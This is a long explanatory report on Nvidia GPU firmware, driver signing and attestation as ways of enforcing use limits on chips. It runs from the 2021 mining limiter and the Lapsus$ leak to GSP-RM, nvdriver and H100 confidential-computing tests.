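An expiry date would also have limited the damage, but 470.05 had none, and Smith expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely. The driver's main limitation was that it ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Some other checks also still worked, including the one on the card's connection, so the mistake helped people with one or two cards more than it helped large mining farms.

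### Cards and drivers already in circulation

Nvidia could take driver 470.05 off its website, but it couldn't delete other people's copies or make the cards it had already sold reject the driver, so it changed the cards it had not yet sold.

The new cards had to reject driver 470.05 but accept 466.27, which was newer despite its lower number, so a simple comparison of version numbers would not have worked. Smith guessed that Nvidia had used rollback protection to block any older VBIOS, and that the new VBIOS would require a newer driver, which would enforce the limit. TechPowerUp attributed the change to a new device ID, the number a driver uses to recognise a model of card. Both explanations could be true, since an old driver may not work with a card whose ID it doesn't list.

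Either way, Nvidia made the change before the cards left the factory. The RTX 3060s it had sold since February could still run 470.05, and Nvidia did not label the revised cards differently. It could have offered earlier buyers a stricter VBIOS, but miners would have had no reason to install it. Miners could also ignore the new driver, 466.27, which Nvidia released mainly to support new games.

Lifting the limit was much easier. In October 2022, owners only had to install an ordinary driver update to get their full hash rate back. A government that relied on such a limit would need a way to find out that the manufacturer had lifted it, since the release notes might not mention the change.

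### Recognising one kind of work

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to target because the algorithm was public and every miner had to calculate exactly the same function, since the network would reject any other result. But Nvidia couldn't easily extend the limiter to mining in general. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* pointed out that mining can look like machine learning or cryptography, which Nvidia didn't want to slow.

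Miners could therefore switch to another currency. Before the RTX 3060 went on sale, a YouTuber known as CryptoLeo tested one on other currencies and found two that would earn about $6.50 a day. In the June test of the RTX 3070 Ti, the card would have earned about $4.50 a day from Ethereum without the limiter and about $2.25 with it. The best alternative paid $3.25, so switching cut a miner's loss from half the income to just over a quarter.

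Some evidence conflicts on how narrow the limiter was. Notebookcheck's *The Nvidia GeForce RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate limiter* reported one miner's finding that Ethereum Classic, Ergo and Ravencoin also ran slowly on that card. But Tom's Hardware found that Ravencoin ran normally on the RTX 3070 Ti.

The other weakness was that developers could disguise mining software. The limiter had to judge a program by outward features, such as its pattern of memory use, and developers could change those features as long as the program still produced correct hashes. They could tell immediately from the hash rate whether a change had worked. They could test any number of versions on a single card, then release a successful one to every customer as a download.

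NiceHash delivered its unlock as an update to a mining program, so it probably didn't need to forge a signature. The signature checks protected the limiter's code from changes, but the GPU's owner still chose the program that the limiter had to classify.

Nvidia could have made the limiter trigger more readily, at the risk of slowing cards that weren't being used for mining. Some 3D artists worried about this from the start, though Smith never saw the limiter affect anything except Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060. An artist whose work was mistaken for mining would have lost half the card's speed. If the penalty had been to disable the card, Nvidia would have needed to be far more certain before applying it.

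A limit on particular kinds of AI work would be harder to enforce than the mining limiter. Miners had to compute the function that Ethereum prescribed, while AI developers can redesign the calculation and still get a useful model. Licences that restrict the total amount of computing avoid this problem because they don't require the chip to detect what kind of work it is doing.

### The theft of Nvidia's data

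On 23 February 2022, about ten weeks before NiceHash's full unlock, Nvidia discovered that intruders had broken into its systems. Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* quoted Nvidia as confirming that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information, and had begun to publish it. A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. It said it had a terabyte of data, including chip designs, driver and firmware files and "everything about Falcon", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer*.

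The thieves demanded a firmware update that would remove the limiter from every RTX 30-series card, and in return offered to keep a folder of hardware secrets private, as HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* reported. They then demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open-source. A security analyst told The Daily Swig, in *Unusual demand follows request that hardware firm removes mining hashrate limiters*, that he could not think of another case with such odd non-monetary demands.

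Lapsus$ also claimed to be selling its own bypass for the limiter. Tom's Hardware doubted this, since a group that could already remove the limit had little need to ask Nvidia to do it. The group had not published a bypass by the time police appeared to have arrested its members. The stolen source code might have helped someone else defeat the limiter, but there is no evidence that NiceHash used it, and mining programs had reached 70% of the full rate six months before the theft.

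The part of the stolen data that Lapsus$ published included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which criminals soon used to sign malware. A code-signing certificate links a public key to a company's name, and an outside body called a certificate authority vouches for that link, as ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) explains.

These certificates were for Windows drivers and programs. According to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, one had been valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with expired certificates. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) quotes a Microsoft rule that allowed this for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. The older certificate qualified, but the newer one would have qualified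 only if it was issued before that date.

Windows trusts a driver because a certificate authority issued the signer's certificate, whereas a GPU checks its firmware against Nvidia's own key. The thieves therefore could not have used these certificates to sign a VBIOS or Falcon firmware, but they might have been able to make Windows load an altered Nvidia driver. Whether an RTX 3060 would then have accepted that driver depends on details of the handshake that Nvidia did not disclose.

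No firmware signing key is known to have been in the leak. The only first-hand remark on the question is an anonymous reader's comment under AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware*, a TechPowerUp news item. The reader had found Nvidia's signing program among the files but doubted that the keys were there, and admitted to not having "looked too closely". This is weak evidence, and Lapsus$ had published only about 20 gigabytes of the terabyte it claimed to hold. But later events also suggest that no key for the RTX 30 series leaked. Such a key would have let anyone sign an altered VBIOS for those cards, yet the hobbyists who defeated the VBIOS lock in 2023 did so only on cards up to the previous generation.

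A stolen firmware key would have been much harder to deal with than the certificates. IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reports that a security consultant expected Microsoft to add the certificates to a revocation list. Windows would then stop loading drivers signed with them. A GPU's trusted key is permanent, so every chip already sold would keep accepting any firmware the thieves signed, unless the designers had included a spare key and a way to retire the first.

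## The 2022 move of driver logic into the GPU System Processor

On 11 May 2022, less than three months after Lapsus$ had demanded open-source drivers, Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the core of the operating system. Anyone could read, change and share that code, but Nvidia had also moved much of the driver's work out of those modules and into signed firmware on the GPU. An owner can delete a limit from the published code and rebuild the module, but has to defeat the signature check to remove one from the firmware.

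### A driver in two halves

Nvidia calls the core of its driver the Resource Manager (RM). The RM starts the GPU, sets its clock speeds and divides its use among programs. At first, nearly all of the RM ran on the host computer. The Turing generation of 2018 added the GPU System Processor (GSP), a RISC-V processor that can do much of this work on the GPU itself. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia's names for the two parts of the RM, which are CPU-RM for the part on the host's main processor and GSP-RM for the part on the GSP.

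Nvidia says it made the move for speed. According to its *GSP Firmware*, the GSP can access the GPU's internals with less delay than the host can.

GSP-RM is a file that comes with the driver. The GPU doesn't keep a copy, so the host supplies the file at each start. On Ampere cards, the Booter program checks the file's signature. On Hopper and Blackwell, a program verified by the Foundation Security Processor checks it, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

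### A change of clock speed, step by step

Suppose a data centre's operator wants to hold a GPU at a lower clock speed to save electricity.

1. The operator types a command into nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool, which passes the request to the kernel module on the host.

2. The kernel module writes a message that names the function it needs and the new speed. It puts the message in a queue, in memory that the host and the GSP can both reach.

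3. The GSP reads the message, and GSP-RM, which contains the code for managing clocks, changes the setting or rejects the request.

4. GSP-RM sends back a result or an error, and the kernel module passes it on to nvidia-smi.

Programmers call this a remote procedure call, because a program on one processor uses a function that runs on another. The technical blog threedots.ovh examined Nvidia's files in 2022. It described the set of these calls as extensive and compared it to how Apple's recent chips handle their displays.

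If GSP-RM doesn't respond, the kernel module can't take over its work. In November 2026, a user on Nvidia's support forum reported that calls to the GSP on a Titan RTX timed out when a monitor reconnected, and that only a reboot helped.

GSP-RM can also keep running after the host's driver has unloaded. In May 2026, Courbot warned in *gpu: nova-core: run unload sequence upon unbinding* that the GSP might then go on using shared memory that Linux had since reassigned. Courbot's patches make the driver notify the GSP before unloading.

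### What Nvidia published

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Releases Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (2022) reprinted Nvidia's announcement. Nvidia offered the modules' code under the open-source GPL and MIT licences, beginning with driver release 515. It considered the modules ready for production on Turing and Ampere data-centre GPUs. On gaming and workstation cards they were of "alpha quality", and users had to enable them with a special setting.

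Two parts of the driver stayed closed: GSP-RM and the libraries that programs use directly, including CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on a GPU. The kernel module, the firmware and the libraries all had to come from the same release.

Nvidia also kept control of the published modules. Each release is a snapshot of a code base that Nvidia maintains internally, and Nvidia decides which outside changes to accept. It didn't propose the modules for inclusion in Linux because they didn't follow the kernel's conventions.

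Canonical, SUSE and Red Hat, the companies behind three large Linux distributions, welcomed the release. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* reported an objection from Hector Martin, a developer on Asahi Linux, a project to run Linux on Apple's computers. Martin said Nvidia had put most of the kernel driver into firmware and then published a driver that calls it. Martin counted almost 900 functions in a firmware file of about 34 MB, but also thought patents and licensing agreements might have stopped Nvidia from publishing more.

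### How much of the driver moved

File sizes seem to confirm Martin's claim. The blog threedots.ovh found that the prebuilt core of the main kernel module took up 6.3 MB in the first open release, compared with 44 MB in the closed version. It lists the GSP firmware at 39 MB. It looks as though Nvidia moved about 38 MB from the module into the firmware.

These figures exaggerate the move. The closed module also supports older cards that have no GSP, and it contains firmware for other small processors. The GSP file is mostly data. According to threedots.ovh's list of its contents, its main program consists of about 28 MB of writable data and about 9 MB of machine code.

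But 9 MB is still more than the whole core of the open module, so Martin's main point is still correct. It is also enough for far more than 900 functions, so Martin was presumably counting only those that the host can call. The display-control module hardly changed in size, from 1.5 MB in the closed version to 1.8 MB in the open one.

The 44 MB of code had never been open, and Nvidia had obscured the names inside it to hinder reverse engineering, so the move did not necessarily hide code that people could read before. As threedots.ovh pointed out, moving the work to the GSP let Nvidia keep proprietary code out of the Linux kernel without publishing it. Nvidia had been introducing the GSP-based driver in stages for about a year, so the plan also predates the theft of Nvidia's data.

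Owners lost the ability to change the code. The closed module ran on a computer they controlled, so a patient owner could alter its machine code and load the result. Owners can still study GSP-RM, as Martin and threedots.ovh did, but the GPU won't run an altered copy.

Nvidia opened part of its driver and moved most of the rest to where its customers cannot edit it. The move matters more for use limits than the opening does. Outsiders still have some protection against secret limits, because a skilled reader could look for one in the machine code.

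### nouveau gets its clocks back

The release helped nouveau through firmware as well as published code. Nvidia said in its announcement that nouveau could use the same firmware as Nvidia's own driver. On Turing and later cards, that firmware, GSP-RM, does the reclocking that nouveau couldn't do on the GTX 900 and GTX 10 series.

Ben Skeggs wrote most of the code nouveau needed to use the GSP, then stepped down from the project. David Airlie, another kernel developer, updated the code and got it merged into Linux 6.7 in late 2023. According to Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*, nouveau used the GSP by default only on the Ada generation (the RTX 40 series), and owners of Turing and Ampere cards had to turn it on.

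Nvidia's engineers then added the GSP files to linux-firmware, the shared collection from which Linux distributions take their firmware. Distributions can therefore ship GSP-RM to users, although its source code remains closed. The files for three GPU generations took up 62 MB, compared with 80 MB for AMD's folder in the same collection, which covered more than a decade of GPUs.

The 62 MB could grow quickly, because Nvidia doesn't keep the interface between GSP-RM and the host stable. A new version may use different messages, so a driver written for one version may need changes to work with the next. Nouveau's developers chose the firmware from release 535 and planned to stay with it as long as possible.

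The open-source drivers have become much faster since the years when Nvidia's driver was often around ten times as fast. When Linux 6.7 added GSP support, Phoronix still warned readers not to expect nouveau to match Nvidia's driver. By 2025, the open-source drivers were competitive with it in several tests on RTX 40 and 50 cards, according to daily.dev's summary of a year of Phoronix's reporting. These tests compared complete sets of software, including a new open-source graphics library, so the higher clock speeds account for only part of the improvement.

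### Nova, a driver written for the GSP

Nouveau's maintainers concluded that GPUs with a GSP needed a new driver. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* explains that the firmware now handles most of the hardware details they had reverse-engineered. A driver that supports only these GPUs can therefore be much simpler. Nova, the new driver, supports only Turing and later cards. One part starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it, and another handles graphics.

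Red Hat announced Nova, a driver written in Rust, about a year before its first code was due in Linux 6.15, according to It's FOSS's *Nvidia Driver Written in Rust Could Arrive With Linux Kernel 6.15*. Rust is a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. Nvidia's engineers now write a good deal of the driver. Timur Tabi posted patches for Turing cards in January 2026, and *gpu: nova-core: add Turing support* (Tabi, 2026) is the seventh version of them. Courbot, who wrote nouveau's code for loading signed firmware ten years earlier, also works on Nova.

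Nova was still incomplete in late 2026. In May its support for Blackwell was only a placeholder. In August the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026) that code for Hopper and Blackwell had arrived. Ježek's *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3* described further changes waiting for Linux 7.3. The next large feature will let several virtual machines share a GPU. In *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (2026), Maldonado expected part of it in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6.

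Nova's host code will all be open source, but the driver can't do anything useful until GSP-RM is running. In 2014, an owner who disliked Nvidia's driver could hope that a community driver would avoid Nvidia's code altogether. On a recent card, a community driver still sends its messages to the same signed program that Nvidia's driver uses.

### Which GPUs can run without GSP-RM

Nvidia recommended the open modules more strongly at each stage of the transition. In July 2024, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) announced that they would become the default from release 560. Nvidia judged that applications by then ran at least as fast with them as with the closed modules.

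The open modules work only through the GSP, so the GPUs that require them also require GSP-RM. The table covers Nvidia's own driver as of late 2026 and is based on Nvidia's documentation.

| Generation | Kernel modules | Can it run without GSP-RM? |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | Closed only, up to release 580 | Yes, these GPUs have no GSP |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada, Hopper | Open or closed | Yes, with the closed modules and the GSP switched off |
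| Grace Hopper (a Hopper GPU combined with Nvidia's own main processor) | Open only | No |
| Blackwell and later | Open only | No |

The second row of the table depends on the setting NVreg_EnableGpuFirmware=0, which makes the closed driver do the GSP's work on the host again. Nvidia's instructions for release 575 don't exclude any GPU generation from this setting. An owner who uses it still needs signed firmware for the GPU's other small processors, but most of the driver's decisions are again made on a computer the owner controls. Someone trying to get around a limit in GSP-RM on an H100 would probably try this first.

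Owners who do so lose several features that, according to Nvidia's current instructions, work only with the open modules. One is confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the owner of the host. But with the GSP off, the closed modules start the GPU and wake it from power-saving modes faster, and in some situations the GPU uses slightly less power. None of these differences would deter an owner with a strong reason to avoid a limit.

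Nouveau requires GSP-RM starting one generation earlier, with Ada. Turing and Ampere cards can run without it, but only at lower clock speeds.

### Deleting limits from host code

Nvidia uses software to reserve some features for its more expensive products. The nvdriver project, first released on 29 November 2026, shows how easily owners can remove such restrictions when the software runs on the host. It replaces Nvidia's main kernel module, and its developers wrote it using AI-assisted reverse engineering, according to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026).

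InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?*, whose author read the project's code, lists the restrictions that nvdriver is meant to remove:

- a block on direct transfers between gaming cards, which help when a large AI model is spread over several GPUs
- a cap on the number of videos that a card can encode at once
- licence checks for sharing a GPU among virtual machines
- a refusal to run CUDA on CMP cards, the line that Nvidia sold to cryptocurrency miners in 2021

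Most of these removals were not new. Other people had worked them out earlier, and nvdriver's developers collected them in one module.

A restriction of this kind can be just a few lines of code that look up the card's model number and return an error if the feature isn't meant for that model. An owner can delete those lines, rebuild the module and load it, and nothing on the GPU checks whether the module is Nvidia's original.

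Keeping the source code closed doesn't prevent this either. On an RTX 3090, one contributor got direct transfers between cards partly working, but only with an altered copy of Nvidia's closed CUDA library. Writing to the other card's memory worked, but reading from it froze the computer. The library was harder to change than published code would have been, but it had no signature check to stop the altered copy from running.

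The evidence from nvdriver is limited because its developers have thoroughly tested it only on Tesla V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017 that have no GSP. Early testers couldn't get the GPU's firmware to start on two newer chips, one Turing and one Ada, but Langner (2026), in *nvdriver*, reported a day later that CUDA had run briefly on an RTX 3090, an RTX 4060 and a laptop RTX 3050 Ti.

The V100 results do illustrate a limit on speed. In the project's own tests, running the card's memory at 1,107 MHz, instead of the 877.5 MHz that Nvidia set for this model, raised memory bandwidth by 27%, from 822 to 1,042 gigabytes per second. At the normal clock the advantage almost disappeared, and in one test of generating text with a language model, nvdriver was about 3.5% slower than Nvidia's driver. One user reported crashes and unusable results at the higher clock. The owner of a V100 can take that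 risk because software on the host can set the memory clock.

On a Blackwell card the equivalent code is in GSP-RM, which Nvdriver doesn't replace. Nvdriver extracts Nvidia's signed firmware from the official driver package and loads it unchanged, so any limit in the firmware would remain.

### What a limit in GSP-RM could control

The division of labour determines which limits Nvidia could put out of an owner's reach.

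| Task | Where the code runs |
|---|---|
| Starting the GPU and managing its power, clock speeds and temperature | GSP-RM |
| Creating virtual GPUs for virtual machines | GSP-RM, on the host's instruction |
| Loading GSP-RM and sending requests to it | The kernel module on the host |
| Enforcing the product restrictions that nvdriver removes | Software on the host |
| Translating programs into GPU instructions | Libraries on the host |
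| Carrying out a program's calculations | The GPU's arithmetic units |

A cap on clock speed would be the easiest limit to add, since GSP-RM already sets the clock speed. Nvidia could also write a version of GSP-RM that does not finish starting the GPU without some form of permission. Either limit would apply whichever driver the owner used.

Limits on what a program computes would be much harder to enforce. GSP-RM helps set up the queues through which programs send work to the GPU, but after that the programs fill the queues directly, and GSP-RM doesn't inspect each calculation. To single out the training of a large AI model, it would have to infer the program's purpose from outward signs, as the mining limiter did.

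Nvidia could move some of the host's restrictions into GSP-RM. The restriction on direct transfers between cards is a plausible candidate, because the GPU has to be set up for such transfers. Nvidia has had little commercial reason to do this for gaming cards, since most customers never modify the driver's code. A government that wanted to limit how many chips can work together would have a stronger reason to ask for this change.

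### Getting around a limit in GSP-RM

If Nvidia added a clock limit to GSP-RM and an owner edited it out, the modified firmware would fail its signature check. On Blackwell, neither Nvidia's driver nor nouveau could then use the GPU.

The owner's easiest alternative would be to keep using an older firmware file with its matching driver, unless rollback protection blocked it. Many people have copies of each version that Nvidia has published for Linux, just as many had copies of driver 470.05.

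The unstable interface works slightly in Nvidia's favour here. Because all parts of the driver must match, an owner who keeps the old firmware also has to keep the old kernel module and, with Nvidia's own software, the old libraries. The owner would miss later improvements and fixes, but a data centre that runs a settled set of programs could do without them for years.

A limit would be harder to evade if Nvidia included it in the first firmware for a new GPU generation, because the owner would have no earlier version to go back to. The GSP file that threedots.ovh examined contains separate signatures for four chip families, and a GPU from a later family needs a file that Nvidia signed for that family. As with the earlier Falcon files, none of the signatures is specific to an individual chip, so GSP-RM would have to read the chip's identity while running to treat one owner's GPU differently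 from another's.

An owner could also look for a bug in GSP-RM itself. It accepts messages from a host that the owner controls, and those messages can call almost 900 functions, any of which might mishandle a badly formed message. The GPU checks GSP-RM's signature before GSP-RM starts, so that check wouldn't catch such an attack. A small program that only enforced the limit would be easier to check for bugs.

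## Secure boot and attestation on Hopper and Blackwell chips

An owner might keep an old GSP-RM firmware file to escape a limit without telling anyone. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, introduced in 2022, and their Blackwell successors make this harder to hide because they can send a remote party signed evidence of the firmware they are running. Nvidia built this attestation feature for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company whose computers process it.

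Suppose a hospital rents a cloud GPU to run an AI model on patient records. It can keep the records in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the main processor encrypts with a key the cloud company never gets. Intel and AMD sell processors that do this. In Nvidia's confidential mode, the virtual machine sends the records to the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts them inside a protected region of its own memory that the host computer can't read.

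According to Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, confidential mode has to withstand an attacker who controls the host's operating system and can rewrite the VBIOS, tap the connection between the main processor and the GPU, and remove the GPU from the machine. The owner of a chip under a use limit could do all of these things too. But confidential mode is optional, and although the hospital has good reason to turn it on, an owner who is evading a limit would leave it off.

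### The boot chain

On Ampere, the driver had to steer several processors through a series of start-up stages. On Hopper and Blackwell, it sends one message to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) and waits for the answer. The whole sequence goes like this:

1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip starts first. It is a CEC1736 controller from the chip maker Microchip, and Nvidia's engineers call it the external root of trust. It verifies the FSP's firmware.

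2. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without any help from the host. The code in the ROM verifies the FSP's firmware again.

3. When the driver loads, it watches a register until the FSP has finished starting. Then it sends what the Linux kernel documentation calls a Chain of Trust message. This contains the address of the first-stage firmware in the computer's main memory, a SHA-384 hash of that firmware, a public key and a signature. The key and signature use RSA, the scheme in the small worked example earlier. The message also includes the address of the start-up settings for the GPU System Processor (GSP).

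4. The FSP copies the first-stage firmware, verifies its signature and starts it.

5. The first-stage firmware sets aside some of the GPU's memory, copies GSP-RM into it, verifies the copy and starts it on the GSP.

6. The FSP replies to the driver with a success or error code.

In steps 4 and 5 the GPU copies the file before checking the signature, so an owner gains nothing by swapping the original in main memory afterwards. Maxwell's loader guarded against the same trick by locking its memory first.

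The driver supplies the public key in step 3, so the security of the whole chain depends on the FSP distinguishing Nvidia's key from one the owner generated. The kernel documentation doesn't explain how the FSP does this.

An Nvidia engineer explained the external chip's purpose in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. The chip controls updates to the board's flash memory, which holds firmware, so Nvidia also uses it to read and verify the memory's contents. It can attest to itself and to those contents without going through the host. The engineer considered it more fundamental than the FSP because it starts first.

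For enforcing a use limit, having two components check the firmware matters more than which one checks it first. A separate chip on a circuit board is easier to remove or replace than a ROM inside the GPU, but an owner who removed or replaced the chip would still have to get past the FSP's ROM, which checks the same firmware.

### Disagreements about the security engine

Published accounts of this chain differ on the role of SEC2, the security engine that ran the Booter program on Ampere. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 has no part in starting Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. But Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver that can start the GSP through SEC2 from Blackwell onwards, using a procedure much like the one for the FSP. Nvidia's engineer gave the order as FSP, then GSP, then SEC2, which would mean that the GSP starts SEC2.

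These accounts could all be correct. The engineer was answering a question about Hopper, and the kernel documentation covers one driver, Nova, which may use only the FSP route. Nvidia may also have limited the SEC2 route to some Blackwell models.

It is also unclear which processor produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia named the FSP in a 2023 talk but SEC2 in its patents. Nvidia's engineer on the forum said that a partition of the GSP's firmware signs the messages. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for security, since customers have to trust both the FSP and SEC2 anyway. That is a reasonable view for a customer, but anyone judging how well the signing key is protected from a determined owner would want to know which firmware can use the key, because a bug in that firmware might let the owner sign false reports.

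Nvidia hasn't been willing to settle the matter in public. A developer asked in *About CE and SEC2*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, how SEC2 works with the engine that copies data. The reply was that these are internal names that the company does not document further.

### Settings that change without new firmware

Nvidia normally changes what signed firmware does by signing a new version. Product Reconfiguration Control (PRC) can change some of a GPU's behaviour without new firmware. The FSP holds a set of numbered settings, which Nvidia calls knobs, and reads or changes them on request.

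According to the kernel documentation, the settings include memory error correction, confidential mode, the sharing of a GPU among virtual machines, and the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Each setting has an active value, which applies until the GPU next restarts, and a persistent value, which applies from then on. The card keeps the persistent value in a small permanent memory, so it survives a power cut or a new driver.

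Only a few of the setting numbers have a public explanation. *gpu: nova-core: read vGPU mode from FSP via PRC protocol* (Wang, 2026) lets the Nova driver read setting 41, which is 1 if virtual machines can share the GPU and 0 if they can't. Nova treats any other value as an error. Wang's code only reads the setting, although the protocol also allows changing it.

Nvidia's public administration tool can make those changes. Its release notes, Nvidia's *Releases*, show that the version of 7 May 2026 added a command that writes a new value directly to a setting identified by its number. The notes also mention settings, including number 34, that the tool has to change to turn on confidential mode on Hopper but not on Blackwell. So the list of settings varies between generations, and a limit that used one of them would need checking on each generation.

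The permission to change a setting can itself be changed. Large servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that manages the machine even when the main processor is off. Nvidia's software for this controller keeps separate permissions for the host and for DOE, a message channel over the GPU's ordinary connection to the computer. In *Adding fixes to correctly update PRCKnob over DOE*, the developer raghulr corrected a bug that set these permissions wrongly when a request came through DOE. On Nvidia's GB200 systems, which contain Blackwell GPUs, the software has permissions for 22 features, including limits on clock speed and power, and the disabling of NVLink.

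That list is close to what a government might want to limit. Since 2014, a file signed by Nvidia has worked on every chip of the same model. PRC would also help with this problem, because Nvidia could ship identical firmware to everyone and turn on a limit in individual chips by changing a setting.

At present, however, the permissions appear to divide control between parts of the customer's equipment. A cloud company can use them to stop its tenants from reconfiguring a GPU, but it usually owns both the host and the management controller. To restrict owners with PRC, Nvidia would have to make the FSP reject change requests that lacked a valid signature from Nvidia or a regulator. Otherwise an owner could turn the limit off with the same command that turned it on.

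### How a GPU proves what it is running

In attestation, the GPU supplies evidence and a program called a verifier judges it. For confidential computing, the verifier runs inside the customer's virtual machine. Gu and colleagues recorded the process on an H100 by intercepting calls in Nvidia's driver and attestation software:

1. The GPU begins with its device identity key, the secret that Nvidia burned into its fuses at the factory.

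2. During start-up, the GPU combines the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. A measurement here is a hash of a piece of code or of a group of settings.

3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, each signed with the key of the one above it. The GPU supplies the lowest two, one for the attestation key and one for the device identity key. The driver supplies the others, which Nvidia calls the Provisioner, Model and Root certificates. The verifier discards the driver's Root certificate and uses its own copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.

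4. The verifier checks the signatures and asks Nvidia's online revocation service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates.

5. It then requests the attestation report and checks that the attestation key signed it. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash, and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and VBIOS.

6. The verifier uses those versions to download signed lists of reference values from another Nvidia service. It compares the measurements in the report with the values that Nvidia allows.

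7. If any measurement differs, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the customer can put the GPU into its ready state and send it work.

A failed check leads the customer to withhold the data, but the GPU still works for somebody who never asks for a report.

Nvidia makes the chip, signs its certificate, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. The last two roles give the company some control over chips it has already sold. If it revokes a chip's certificate, that chip will fail every check that consults the revocation service, wherever the chip is. Nvidia can treat firmware similarly. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a table of the combinations it supports, gives a status for the reference values of each VBIOS version. One possible status is CERTHOLD, which apparently means a hold on the certificate behind those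 values.

Nvidia had no comparable attestation in 2021, so it could not tell who was still using driver 470.05 to avoid the mining limiter. With attestation, the old software would still run, but its owner would fail any check that required a newer version. This is useful only if failing has consequences, such as losing a cloud customer or an export licence.

According to Nvidia's compatibility matrix, customers who use these security features have no support for going back from version 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper server firmware to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the GPU blocks the older version, which would be rollback protection, or only that Nvidia won't help customers who install it.

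Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list minimum VBIOS versions for confidential mode on the H800 and H20 as well as the H100 and H200. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for China, to comply with successive American export rules. A scheme that relied on attestation could therefore cover some chips already in China, if their owners agreed to take part.

### What a passing report leaves open

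A passing report is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU signed it, that Nvidia hasn't revoked the chip's certificates, and that the firmware and settings the GPU measured were on Nvidia's list. An owner can't produce one by editing a file or buying a different brand of chip. If Nvidia put a use limit into GSP-RM and accepted only versions with the limit, a passing report would also show that the limit was in place when the GPU took its measurements.

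An attestation report wouldn't show what the GPU was being used for. Its 64 records cover the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the programs that customers load later. The same report could come from a GPU that is training a large model, forecasting the weather or doing nothing.

The main processor can fill part of this gap. On an Intel machine, the processor signs a measurement of the software that starts inside the confidential virtual machine. An inspector who received this measurement and the GPU's report could check that an approved program had started on a genuine GPU. But the owner would have to agree to run an approved program, and someone would have to study that program closely enough to know what it could do with new data.

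Confidential mode also makes it harder to observe a GPU's work from outside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that Nvidia's profiling tools stop tracing GPU programs in this mode and that the usual timers become unreliable. Nvidia restricted profiling deliberately, because detailed timings can leak a customer's secrets. Proposals to measure AI training with the GPU's performance counters would need an exception to that policy or a measuring program inside the protected area.

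The attestation report doesn't include the name of the chip's owner. The certificates identify the chip, and Nvidia may know which company first bought it, but reselling the chip doesn't change its fuses. A regulator would need a separate register of owners and some way to keep it up to date.

The attestation report also does not contain the GPU's location. It travels over an ordinary network, so a GPU in one country can respond to a request meant for a GPU in another, and the signature will be valid whichever GPU responds. Nvidia's later location service therefore combines attestation with other evidence.

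An attestation report describes the GPU's state at a single moment. An owner could pass the check, then restart the GPU with older firmware and keep using it. Frequent checks at unpredictable times would make that harder, but they would do nothing about a smuggled GPU whose owner never replies.

### Tests on an H100

Most public knowledge of how confidential mode works internally comes from a study Gu and colleagues presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. They added recording code to Nvidia's open kernel modules and put altered libraries underneath the closed software to see what passed between the host and the GPU. They compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Their server had eight H100s and two AMD processors but could run confidential mode with only one GPU at a time.

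One test measured how much of the GPU the host could still read. In normal mode, an administrator can read and change many of the GPU's registers through a 16-megabyte window in the computer's address space. Nvidia blocks access to most of that window in confidential mode. The researchers wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, and ran it in both modes.

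| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable register values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, which is strong evidence that the firewall works. But Gu and colleagues read the registers without trying to write to them. They also couldn't tell what most of the remaining 1,042 do, because Nvidia keeps the register descriptions secret. They asked Nvidia to explain why these registers have to stay visible.

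In another test, the researchers intercepted messages between the driver and GSP-RM and decoded them using the codes for 1,588 types of command, which they had extracted from Nvidia's software development kit. In 2022, Hector Martin had counted almost 900 functions in the firmware. The two counts may not cover the same things, but both suggest that a large amount of code has to handle messages from the host correctly.

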